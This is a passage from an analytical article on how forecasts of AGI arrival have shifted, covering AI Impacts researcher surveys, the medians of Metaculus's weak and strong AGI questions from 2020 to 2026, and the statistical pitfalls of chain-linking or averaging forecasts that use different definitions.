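| 2016 and 2022 | 39 → 38 (−3%) | 116 → 142 (+22%) |
| 2022 and 2023 | 37 → 24 (−35%) | 141 → 93 (−34%) |
| 2023 and 2024 | 23 → 18 (−22%) | 92 → 74 (−20%) |

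We would expect this if the wording multiplies the time remaining, as it seemed to in the earlier surveys. FAOL fell by more years mostly because it started further away. The match makes the shift since 2022 more credible, because the team randomly assigned the two questions to different respondents. But a change in who replies to the survey would affect both questions, so the match isn't fully independent confirmation.

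Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI barely changed, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later. The FAOL date has therefore moved 66 years earlier since 2022 but only 40 years earlier since 2016. The date for a 10% chance of FAOL went from 2036 in the 2016 survey to 2050 in 2022 and 2037 in 2023, so in 2023 it was still a year later than in 2016.

HLMI is probably the better question for measuring change. More people answer it, and its 50% date in 2023 was 24 years ahead, within the 40 years that the question covers. The 50% date for FAOL was 93 years ahead, far beyond that question's 50-year limit, so it depended much more on the fitted curves.

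That doesn't make the HLMI date more accurate. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go largely unused for several generations. If they don't, at least one of the two dates isn't a forecast of what its definition describes.

A third question, which doesn't ask for a forecast, provides some support for the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance in their own area AI had covered since they started working in it. Suppose someone has worked on translation for ten years and thinks AI has covered 40% of the distance in that time. At the same speed, the remaining 60% would take another 15 years. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each answer is about one area of research, and AI could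 reach human level in most areas long before it could do every task. The projection also assumes a constant speed, though 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

### Songs, laundry and sorting algorithms

Respondents also estimate when much narrower tasks will be feasible for AI, such as folding laundry as well as a clothing shop employee can, or faking a new song by a particular artist. In 2023 the team gave each respondent four of 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task.

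The 2022 survey included 32 of those tasks in the same words. Between the two surveys, the 50% date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. If each date had been equally likely to move earlier or later, at least 21 would have moved earlier about one time in 18, so the count is only weak evidence of a shift.

The average shift is more convincing. The dates moved one year earlier on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so a typical task could have moved anywhere from three years earlier to one year later. For 32 tasks, that implies a standard error of about 0.35 years. The paper gives 0.18 but doesn't show the calculation. A one-year shift is large compared with either figure, but the tasks aren't fully independent because the same people answered about several of them.

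Most of the tasks were already close, so a one-year shift is a larger share of the time remaining than it would be for HLMI, whose date moved 13 years earlier. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Suppose researchers in mid-2022 placed a task eight years away, and its date had moved one year earlier by October 2023. After those 14 months, the task would be just under six years away, a fall of 27% in the time remaining. The same calculation for HLMI, from 38 years to 24, gives 37%. Measured this way, the forecasts for tasks still moved less than the forecast for HLMI, but the difference is far smaller than a factor of 13.

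Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 14 years earlier, but most of the narrower forecasts moved later. Of the 18 tasks for which Grace and colleagues report a change since 2016, 15 moved later and three earlier. The automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were also later in 2023 than in 2016, although all three had moved earlier since 2022. The date for AI researchers was earlier than in 2016.

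Part of this comes from the survey's design. The team kept the 2016 tasks in the survey whether or not it thought AI could already do them. But the questions ask how far in the future a task lies, and the curves the team fits to the answers start on the day of the survey, so the combined date is always in the future. If researchers in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2021, the date in the 2023 survey had to be at least two years later, even if every respondent knew that AI had already done it.

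Several tasks had arguably reached that point by October 2023:

- **Simple programs.** The task is to write readable Python code for algorithms like quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, from a specification and some examples. Chatbots were doing this routinely.
- **A history essay.** The essay has to earn a high grade in a high-school class and get past plagiarism detectors. OpenAI had reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays.
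- **Poker.** A program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. The survey asks for play good enough to win the World Series of Poker, a tournament with thousands of entrants, so this one is open to dispute.

Some respondents may have read such tasks strictly, and others may not have known what AI could do outside their own specialty. Either way, a short-range milestone becomes less useful for tracking opinion once its original date has passed. The problem is smaller between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only 14 months apart, and there it works against the finding that dates moved earlier.

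That explanation can't account for the later forecast for surgeons. Researchers in 2016 already thought surgeons were decades from being automated, so that date had room to move earlier. At least some of the shift toward later dates between 2016 and 2022 was therefore probably real. A real shift fits the later forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) better than the slightly earlier one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

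### From two venues to six

The largest fall in the series coincides with the largest change in the sample. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, because it was sharing the list with another survey. In 2023 it wrote to all the authors it could reach at those two conferences and four new venues. If people who publish at the new venues expect HLMI sooner, the forecast date could have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

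Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. For FAOL, the 50% dates of the original-venue and new-venue groups were 6.3 years apart. Since the new group was 42% of the sample, adding it could have moved the combined date by only two or three years in either direction, whereas the FAOL date fell by 48 years.

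The 2022 forecast gave HLMI roughly a one in three chance by 2047, judging by its 10% and 50% dates. If authors at the two original conferences still believed that in 2023, the others would have had to give a chance of around 70% to bring the average up to 50%. A gap that wide would have been obvious in the comparison. The change of venues therefore explains little or none of the 13-year fall, and it can't have contributed to the five-year fall after that, because the 2024 survey used the same six venues.

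The dates in this series all come from fresh samples, so the respondents change between surveys even when the venues stay the same. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and asked them the same questions again, to form a "matched panel" for comparing the same researchers over time.

### Who didn't reply

Most invited researchers don't reply, and the share who do has fallen in every round. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the third survey, suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI risk had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. The same could be true of researchers who think AGI is far off.

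Grace and colleagues took several steps to prevent this in 2023. They told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they offered $50 to 5% of the people on their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive, so people with a strong interest in the subject didn't dominate the sample.

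The team also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics had no clear relationship with the HLMI date, but respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest.

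The effect of the missing Asian researchers is small. About 39% of the respondents whose region is known had studied in Asia. If they were 84% as likely to reply, their share of the whole list would be about 46%, and giving them that weight would move the HLMI date less than a year earlier. (This treats people who work in Asia and people who studied there as the same group, which is only roughly true.)

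A check like this can find differences in age, sex or employer between people who replied and people who didn't, but not differences in opinion. Two professors with the same career and citation count may disagree about HLMI, and the one who thinks the question is silly may be less likely to reply. Like the effect of wording, this bias roughly cancels out between rounds if sceptics were equally reluctant to reply in each one.

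Some other answers suggest that the mix of respondents didn't change much up to 2023. In each of the first three surveys, the median respondent saw a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. If enthusiasts had been replacing sceptics, these numbers would probably have risen. This is weak evidence, because people tend to give round numbers, and a median of round numbers doesn't change easily.

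The drop in the response rate is too small to explain the 13-year fall. The published 15% for 2023 leaves out addresses that bounced. With those included, the response rate was 13.8%, against about 17% the year before, so an equally long list yielded about a fifth fewer replies. Suppose that nobody had changed their mind, and that the missing fifth all thought HLMI had no chance of arriving by 2047. Removing them would raise the average chance from about 33% to 41%, short of the 50% that the survey found. For the average to reach 50% without anyone changing their mind, people who expected HLMI sooner would also have had to replace some of those who expected it later.

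The five-year fall to 2042 is less secure. The team sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, then removed 472 from people it had invited by mistake. The remaining 1,580 are 8.0% of the list, about 42% fewer usable responses per invitation than in 2023. In the 2023 forecast, HLMI had a little over a 40% chance of arriving by 2042. If the missing 42%, who would have replied at the 2023 response rate, had put that chance at about 30% on average and everyone else put it at 50%, the date would have fallen by five years with no change of opinion. There is no particular reason to think that the missing people were so different, but a gap of that size is well within the range of disagreement among AI researchers.

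Another change in the sample works in the opposite direction. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey recruits from. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as their public statements suggest, their shrinking share of the sample has made the fall look smaller than it was.

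## What the Metaculus dates did from 2020 to 2026

The researcher surveys give four readings in eight years, whereas Metaculus updates its dates continuously. The weak question's dates are also nearly comparable over time, because its four tests appear never to have changed.

### Dating the old values

Many of the old values survive only in stored copies of Metaculus pages, and the contents of a copy can be much older than the date it was stored. One copy stored in 2025 still has the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which Metaculus had dropped by early 2023.

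The problem is harder to spot when only the numbers are old. A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* stored in November 2025 gives the strong question a median of 29 November 2031, but Metaculus was displaying June 2033 on 30 October 2025. Anyone who trusted both storage dates would conclude that the median had fallen by a year and a half within weeks.

The contents of the November copy are probably at least ten months older than its storage date. The copy lists 1,421 forecasters, but Metaculus already listed 1,437 on 22 December 2024.

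Two copies of the weak question stored in 2025 have the same problem and probably date from late 2024. They list 1,516 and 1,523 forecasters, but the question had 1,663 by 18 July 2025. Both also have a page layout that Metaculus had replaced on the strong question by 22 February 2025.

Some Metaculus lists round the number of forecasters to the nearest hundred but give an exact number of comments. The weak question had 565 comments on 30 October 2025, 617 on 20 June 2026 and 682 on 26 October 2026. Such counts put copies in order but can't date them precisely, because people join and comment in bursts.

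A copy can be current and still show a forecast date in the past. In the copy from 26 October 2026, the weak question's 25th percentile is 23 September 2026. The question can resolve to a date before the judges' ruling, so forecasters can reasonably give some probability to dates that have passed.

### The weak question

The earliest values survive in written reports. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the forecast date at three points: in early 2020, about a year before the article, and at the time of writing. The article mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted the article on 18 July 2023, so it must have appeared between those dates.

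*The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, lists dates that its writer looked up on several days in 2022. The writer doesn't identify the question, but the dates fit the weak one. According to Hadshar, the forecast on 31 October 2022 was 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one.

The values for late 2020 and October 2021 come from April 2022 comments on the chart. Two commenters gave 2032, one for August 2020 and the other for November. The value for February 2021 is from *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Astral Codex Ten. Most values since late 2024 are from copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

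| Date of reading | Forecasters | Median | 25th to 75th percentile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 20 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| August to November 2020 | | 2032 | | Comments on the chart |
| 8 February 2021 | | 2036 | 2029 to 2059 | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| October 2021 | | 2047 | | Comments on the chart |
| Early April 2022 | About 300 | October 2042 | | The Decoder |
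| 12 April 2022 | About 350 | 2036 | | Forum post |
| 19 April 2022 | | November 2032 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| 19 June 2022 | | January 2029 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2028 | | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | | October 2027 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| Probably spring 2023 | | October 2025 | | Manifold |
| March to July 2023 | 747 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
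| Probably late 2024 | 1,516 | November 2027 | December 2025 to June 2032 | Metaculus |
| Probably late 2024 | 1,523 | October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 1,663 | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 1,674 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | About 1,700 | October 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | About 1,700 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | Metaculus |
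| 26 October 2026 | About 1,800 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Metaculus |

(The October 2025 value is the one a Manifold user quoted when creating a market. The market's creation date is uncertain, but the value roughly matches *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, which put weak AGI "a little over two years" away on 24 March 2023.)

The median date is about 23 years earlier than it was in early 2020, and nearly 14 years of that change came between early April and 19 June 2022. Newcomers may account for much of the first week's fall. Readings taken on the same day that spring could also differ by months. On 19 April, the median was in November 2032 at about 2 p.m. and 14 June 2032 at 4:42 p.m.

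Figures quoted from this period went out of date quickly. Hadshar quotes a team in the 2022 forecasting tournament as saying that the weak question's date had moved six years closer that year. That matches the change reported in mid-April, but by the time the tournament was under way that summer, the date had moved more than twice as much closer since early April.

The forecast date has changed little overall since the end of 2022. On 9 December 2022 it was 30 October 2027, and on 26 October 2026 it was 3 September 2027, eight weeks earlier. In between, it ranged from October 2025 to June 2028. Nearly all of the measured shift toward earlier dates on this question therefore happened before 2023.

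### What the first months are worth

The 2050 date is a poor baseline because it rests on about 20 people. If they were a random sample of everyone who might have forecast on the question, there would be a 96% chance that the larger group's median lay between the sixth and fifteenth of their 20 dates, in order. If those dates were spaced three years apart from 2022 to 2079, the median would be about 2050, but the sixth date would be 2037 and the fifteenth 2064. By March 2022 the question had 284 forecasters. If their dates were spread evenly over the same period, the margin would shrink to about three years either side of the median.

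The first forecasters on a new question are also not a random sample, because they are likely to be regular users who look out for new questions. On this question, they had no earlier community forecast to compare with their own. The question's introduction cited surveys with dates ranging from 2040 to well past 2100, which may have drawn their answers toward the middle of the century. If Metaculus weighted forecasts in 2020 as it does now, the newest five of the 20 had more than half the total weight.

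Still, the 2050 date was probably not just an accident, because the median was back at 2047 in October 2021, when the question had been open for 21 months. The low of 2032 in late 2020 is no more reliable as a baseline, since the median moved 15 years later over the following year while the tests stayed the same.

Averaging the displayed date over a year or more would give a better baseline. The surviving readings are too sparse for a proper average, but the two from 2021 give some idea of the result. By October 2026, the date was nine years earlier than in the February 2021 reading and 20 years earlier than in the October 2021 reading.

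### The strong question

For the strong question, the table's last column gives the state of the knowledge test and the end of the range of possible dates. "Stricter" means that a system had to score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. The programming test also changed in 2021 or later, possibly before the first reading in the table.

| Date of reading | Forecasters | Median | 25th to 75th percentile | Source | Knowledge test; range |
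|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | | Mid-2057 | | The Decoder | Stricter; 2199 |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2040 | | Hadshar | Stricter; 2199 |
| 24 March 2023 | | About 2033 | | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* | Stricter; 2199 |
| March to July 2023 | | October 2031 | | The Decoder | Stricter; 2199 |
| Before 22 December 2024 | 1,421 | November 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 | Metaculus | Stricter; 2199 |
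| Probably late 2024 | | July 2032 | | Metaculus | Stricter; 2199 |
| 22 December 2024 | 1,437 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | Metaculus | Stricter; 2199 |
| 22 February 2025 | 1,499 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus | Probably stricter; 2199 |
| 9 August 2025 | 1,741 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | Metaculus | Unclear; 2199 |
| 30 October 2025 | About 1,800 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Metaculus | Unclear; unclear |
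| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | | Longterm Wiki | Easier; 2079 |
| 15 March 2026 | About 1,800 | September 2032 | | Longterm Wiki | Easier; 2079 |
| 20 June 2026 | About 1,900 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Metaculus | Probably easier; 2079 |
| 26 October 2026 | About 1,900 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus | Probably easier; 2079 |

The drop from mid-2057 has some independent support. The tournament team that Hadshar quotes on the weak question also wrote that Metaculus' date for AGI had fallen 15 years "in recent months" to 2042. That implies an earlier date of about 2057, which is later than the weak question's forecast at any point in 2022.

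The date in 2020 is less certain. Sarma and colleagues give about 2070 for Metaculus in that year, but a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* noted that the strong question's date drifted later during 2021. If it started at 2070, it must either have fallen before the drift began or been later than 2070 by the end of 2021. The date may have been that late only briefly, in the first weeks, when few people had forecast. In that case, 2070 would be about as unreliable a baseline as the weak question's 2050.

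The two dates have also moved closer together, from about 15 years apart in spring 2022 to just over three years apart by October 2026. Someone who follows only the strong question will therefore see the forecast shorten more over that period than someone who follows only the other.

### Choosing where to start

On 26 October 2026, the weak question's median was in September 2027 and the strong question's was in November 2030. The next table compares earlier readings with these.

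| Starting point | Weak question's median then | Change by October 2026 | Strong question's median then | Change by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 23 years earlier | | |
| Late 2020 | 2032 | 5 years earlier | | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 20 years earlier | | |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | 15 years earlier | Mid-2057 | 27 years earlier |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | About 1 year earlier | 2040 | About 10 years earlier |
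| March to July 2023 | January 2026 | 20 months later | October 2031 | 11 months earlier |

Two people could therefore both say that the weak question's date had moved earlier "since 2020", with one meaning by 23 years and the other by five, only because they measured from different months of that year.

The results also depend on the final month. If the comparison ended on 20 June 2026, the shift toward earlier dates would be almost ten months smaller for the weak question and 27 months smaller for the strong one. The strong question's date would then have moved more than a year later since 2023, instead of 11 months earlier. A change of a year or two between single readings is therefore weak evidence of a lasting shift.

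### When the spread changes and the median doesn't

Forecasts can change a great deal while the median barely moves. Around late 2024, the weak question's median was November 2027, and in October 2026 it was September 2027. Over the same period, the interval between its 25th and 75th percentiles shrank from six and a half years to three. Some narrowing was likely as early dates passed, but the 75th percentile also moved more than two and a half years earlier, so forecasters had become much less inclined to expect a long wait. In February 2021, the same interval covered 30 years, and forecasters gave about a 10% chance that the event was more than a century away.

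The strong question's spread is harder to interpret. Between 30 October 2025 and 20 June 2026, its median moved four months earlier and its 75th percentile moved four years earlier. Forecasters may have come to think late dates were less likely. But if Metaculus shortened the range after 30 October and discarded the probability beyond 2079, that alone would have moved the 75th percentile earlier by more than the median.

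### Reversals

Neither question's date moved steadily earlier. The weak question's date moved later by 15 years between late 2020 and October 2021. It moved earlier in 2022 and early 2023, then later by about two years by late 2024, and later by another 14 months between August 2025 and June 2026. The strong question's date moved later in 2021 and again in 2025.

In October 2026, both medians were still later than their earliest recorded values, even though they had moved sharply earlier in the previous four months. The weak question's earliest recorded median was October 2025, which it reached in about spring 2023, and its October 2026 median was almost two years later. The strong question's median was seven months later than the one recorded on 22 February 2025. Both medians may have been even earlier at times between the surviving readings.

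The strong question's low in February 2025 may partly reflect a change in who was forecasting. The median date moved 21 months earlier in the two months after 22 December 2024, while the number of forecasters grew by 62. On a question with that many forecasters, the newest 52 forecasts hold half the weight. The newcomers could have caused much of the shift if few existing forecasters updated at the same time.

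The size of the rise that followed depends on which days are compared. 80,000 Hours put it at two years, but the strong question's forecast rose by three years between 22 February 2025 and 26 February 2026.

Some of the movement toward later dates comes from elapsed time alone, and we can roughly estimate how much from the published percentiles. In February 2025, forecasters gave the strong question a 25% chance of resolving by 10 October 2026. If the question were still open on that day and forecasters had learned nothing else, their median would be the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. A straight line between the old median and 75th percentile puts that date in about April 2034.

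The table applies the same method to other periods. It treats the community forecast as one person's view.

| Question and period | Median at the start | Expected from elapsed time alone | Actual median at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 22 February to 30 October 2025 | April 2030 | About the end of 2031 | June 2033 |
| Strong, 22 February 2025 to 26 October 2026 | April 2030 | About April 2034 | November 2030 |
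| Weak, 18 July 2025 to 20 June 2026 | May 2027 | About May 2029 | June 2028 |

Elapsed time accounts for roughly half of the strong question's rise between February and October 2025. The rest suggests that active forecasters had become more doubtful, or that the mix of active forecasters had shifted toward doubters. By October 2026, the median was still later than in February 2025, but more than three years earlier than elapsed time alone would have made it.

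In the year to June 2026, the forecast date for the weak question moved later by less than elapsed time alone would have caused, so the move isn't good evidence that forecasters had lost confidence in early arrival. The estimate of the effect of elapsed time is less secure for the weak question, however, because forecasters who think an existing system may already qualify have no reason to discard all the probability they gave to past dates.

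## Joining forecasts that use different definitions

AI researchers have answered the HLMI question in only four surveys, and the earliest Metaculus dates come from a handful of people, so a fuller record of how AGI forecasts have changed has to include forecasts of other events. An analyst can keep the different series separate, use judgement to convert them to a common definition, or chain-link them by adding up the changes within each series.

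### Keeping only identical wordings

An analyst can avoid most of the problem by comparing only forecasts whose wording stayed the same, but few forecasts qualify. The repeated researcher surveys, the weak question and short stretches of some individuals' forecasts do. LEAP's AGI question did not yet qualify in spring 2026, because panel members had answered it only once.

This method also produces several results. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 40 years earlier. Both are like-for-like comparisons, and the method doesn't show which one is the change in forecasts of "AGI". The surviving questions may also not be typical. A question closes once AI has satisfied it, so the longest series tend to be about milestones that AI was slow to reach.

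### Mapping by judgement

To map forecasts by judgement, an analyst picks one definition and estimates how much earlier or later each forecast would be under that definition. Suppose a 2022 forecast gives 2045 for AI that can do every job, and a 2026 forecast gives 2033 for AI that can do every desk job. An analyst who thinks physical work will take AI four years longer converts 2033 to 2037 and reports a shift of eight years. Another who thinks it will take ten years longer reports a shift of two years. A third who treats the definitions as equivalent reports a shift of twelve years.

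Sometimes the same people have forecast both events, so an analyst can measure the gap between their dates. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, while their forecasts of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists imply a date of around 2080. But that gap of about 20 years can't be applied to people who expect both events within a decade. Metaculus users' dates for the weak and strong questions were 12 years apart in October 2022 and only about three years apart four years later.

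80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts has a table of the dates by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance, without converting the forecasts to a common definition. The dates range from 2026 for the heads of AI companies to 2047 for the tournament's superforecasters, and the forecasts were made between 2022 and January 2025. In the table, 80,000 Hours describes the tournament and Samotsvety as using Metaculus' four-part definition, including robotics. But the tournament had replaced the model car task with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and the Samotsvety definition that Epoch AI quotes is an adversarial Turing test with no robot.

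These labels make the 18-year gap between Samotsvety's 2029 and the superforecasters' 2047 look like a disagreement about when one event will happen. They affect the review's conclusion less, because it is only that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility while many expect it to take much longer. Estimating how many years forecasts have moved would require matching their definitions more accurately.

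### Chain-linking

Statisticians use chain-linking for price indices when the basket of goods changes. They measure the price change within the old basket, then within the new one, and combine the two. The same method can join forecasts that use different definitions.

Suppose the forecast date under definition A moves from 2050 in 2018 to 2040 in 2022, when the series ends. Definition B starts in 2022 at 2045 and reaches 2038 in 2026. Subtracting the last date from the first gives a shift of 12 years. Chain-linking adds the 10-year change under A to the 7-year change under B, for a total shift of 17 years.

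The five-year difference between the results is the gap between the definitions in 2022. Chain-linking assumes that this gap stays constant, so that A would have reached 2033 in 2026 if anyone had still been asking about it. In general, if g is the gap in 2026, then

change in A = 2050 − (2038 − g) = 12 + g.

| Gap between A and B in 2026 | Date under A in 2026 | Change in A since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
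| None | 2038 | 12 years |
| 2 years | 2036 | 14 years |
| 5 years, as in 2022 | 2033 | 17 years |
| 8 years | 2030 | 20 years |

Comparing the first and last dates is therefore correct only if the gap has disappeared. Chain-linking is usually more reasonable, but its assumption needs checking too.

### A test on the researcher surveys

HLMI and FAOL can be used to test chain-linking because researchers kept answering both questions. The gap between their forecast dates varied widely across the four surveys, from 56 to 104 years.

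Suppose the survey team had dropped the HLMI question after 2022 and an analyst had continued the series with FAOL. The FAOL date moved 66 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Subtracting 66 years from the HLMI date in the 2022 survey gives 1994, which is impossible.

Chain-linking works much better here if the analyst combines proportions. The years remaining until FAOL fell from 142 to 74, which is 52% of the earlier value. If the 38 years remaining until HLMI had fallen by the same proportion, about 20 would have been left in 2024, giving a forecast of 2044, compared with the actual forecast of 2042.

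| Question dropped after 2022 | 2024 date from adding changes | 2024 date from multiplying proportions | Actual 2024 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 1994 | 2044 | 2042 |
| FAOL | 2146 | 2091 | 2098 |

A commenter on Samotsvety's forecast expected forecasters to be about as likely to overestimate the years until AGI by a factor of two as to underestimate them by the same factor. This is one reason to compare forecasts in proportions rather than in fixed numbers of years.

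In the invented example, proportional linking reduces the 17-year shift to under 15 years. Under B, the years remaining fall from 23 to 12. Reducing the 18 years that remained under A in 2022 by the same proportion leaves about nine, so by 2026 the forecast under A would have moved to 2035.

But the ratio between two forecasts is not always stable either. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast time remaining fell by 16% for HLMI and rose by 16% for FAOL, so no single rule could have predicted one from the other.

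The gap between forecasts that use two different definitions is most likely to change when AI improves unevenly. If programming advances quickly and robotics doesn't, the forecast date for desk work moves earlier while the date for all work doesn't change. A sudden advance in robotics would then close the gap. The gap also changes if the two questions attract different forecasters, because it then includes the difference between the groups.

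An error in the year used to link the two series carries into every later result. If the first 20 people to forecast on B gave 2045, and the date settled at 2050 a few weeks later as more people joined, starting from 2050 would raise the total shift from 17 years to 22. An analyst can reduce this error by averaging both series over a longer overlap. Overlaps at two different times are even better, because they show whether the gap between the series is changing.

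### The chart of individual forecasts

The target of the 2026 chart of repeated forecasts by the same individuals is AI that can automate most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart includes only people who made at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty, using definitions that the chart's author judged similar enough.

The chart's author acknowledges being lenient about combining different definitions. Some forecasts on the chart are for a "superhuman coder" and others are for AI that can automate 99% of remote work. If someone expects the first in 2028 and the second in 2030, switching from one event to the other would make their forecast appear to move two years later.

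The author also rounded the dates of people's forecasts to 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. This can matter a lot for someone like Lifland, who revised his median several times in 2025. The change in his median from "early" to "late" 2025 could be anything from one year to four, depending on which forecasts represent each period.

The ranges around the dates are even less certain, because people reported different kinds of interval and the author guessed at equivalent 80% intervals. For a normal distribution, an 80% interval is 1.9 times as wide as a 50% interval, so mistaking one for the other could create or hide a large change in confidence.

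The chart is more useful for showing the direction in which each person's forecast changed. Most changes were toward earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and toward later dates in 2025, and everyone who revised their forecast in early 2026 moved it earlier. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu was an exception in 2023 and 2024. Those who moved later in 2025 included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved earlier that year.

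Loose definitions could easily explain a one-year shift in one person's forecast. They are a poor explanation for the 2026 pattern, because everyone who revised would have had to switch to an easier event within the same few months. But the pattern leaves out people who didn't revise, and people whose views haven't changed have less reason to publish a new date.

### Epoch AI's weighted review

In a 2023 literature review, Epoch AI combined five forecasts based on people's judgement and, separately, five based on explicit models. Eight staff members rated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated, and Epoch turned the ratings into weights.

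| Source | Event | 50% date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | HLMI | 2059 | 8% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Strong question | 2039 | 23% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test | 2043 | 40% |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | 17% |
| Holden Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 | 12% |
| **Combined** | | **2045** | |

(Cotra and Karnofsky both worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.)

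To combine the five forecasts, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each and took the weighted geometric mean of the odds. This put the forecasts in the same form, but they still predicted different events, such as a Turing test or an economic transformation. The weights measure trust in each forecast and do not correct for this difference. The review therefore warns readers to treat its combined dates with extra caution.

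Definitions can also change within one person's forecasts. Cotra's 2020 model of the computing power needed for transformative AI had a median of about 2050, and her personal median two years later was 2040. Epoch AI notes that she updated partly because she had lowered her estimate of what would count as transformative, so some of the ten-year shift came from the changed definition.

The five model-based forecasts are even less alike. One estimates when scientists will be able to simulate a whole human brain, which could happen long after other kinds of AI have transformed the economy. The five forecasts' combined 50% date is 2089, but it depends heavily on the weight given to each. Applying each staff member's weights to the published probabilities gives a chance by 2050 that ranges from about 16% to about 41%.

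A combined forecast like this measures change poorly because its parts are updated at different times. Epoch AI first published the review with Samotsvety's 2022 forecast and later replaced that forecast with the one from January 2023. The combined judgement-based forecast now gives a 57% chance by 2050. Using Samotsvety's older forecast instead, with a straight line between its published probabilities, lowers this to about 48%. Updating one of the five sources therefore moved the combined 50% date from after 2050 to 2045.

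### What a combined dashboard measures

Dashboards combine forecasts automatically and update them far more often. One, run by Goodheart Labs, uses forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, where people bet real money. On 23 May 2026 it gave a median of 2031 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043.

If a dashboard averages the probabilities from questions about different events, the result is

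F_avg(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t),

where the weights add up to 1. This is the share of the events, by weight, that forecasters expect to have happened by the end of year t. For example, if three equally weighted milestones have chances of 80%, 40% and 15% by 2030, the average is 45%. It doesn't mean that AGI has a 45% chance of arriving by 2030, unless all three questions happen to be equally good stand-ins for AGI.

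Such an average can move in the wrong direction when the list of questions changes. Suppose AI reaches the easiest milestone and the dashboard drops that question because it has closed. The average of the other two is 27.5%, so the displayed chance falls just after AI has made progress. If the dashboard kept the closed question at 100%, the average would rise to 52%.

The interval is also hard to interpret. If forecasters were certain that one event would happen in 2028 and another in 2041, a dashboard that weighted the two forecasts equally would show an 80% interval of 2028 to 2041. All of that apparent uncertainty would come from the difference between the definitions.

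A dashboard with a fixed list of questions and fixed weights could still show whether forecasters were coming to expect those events earlier. Metaculus's AGI Readiness Index is similar but has a different purpose. It combines forecasts on eight topics, including AI legislation and incident reporting, into a score between −100 and 100. Ånestrand takes a simpler approach to arrival dates and compares the platforms' questions with one another, so readers can see differences in definition that an average would hide.

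### Proposals for standard questions

Sarma and colleagues recommend standard question formats and resolution criteria to make forecasts from different platforms easier to compare. They also want someone to document the assumptions of the leading forecasting models side by side. They write that small teams currently build the influential models and that outsiders don't systematically try to reproduce the results.

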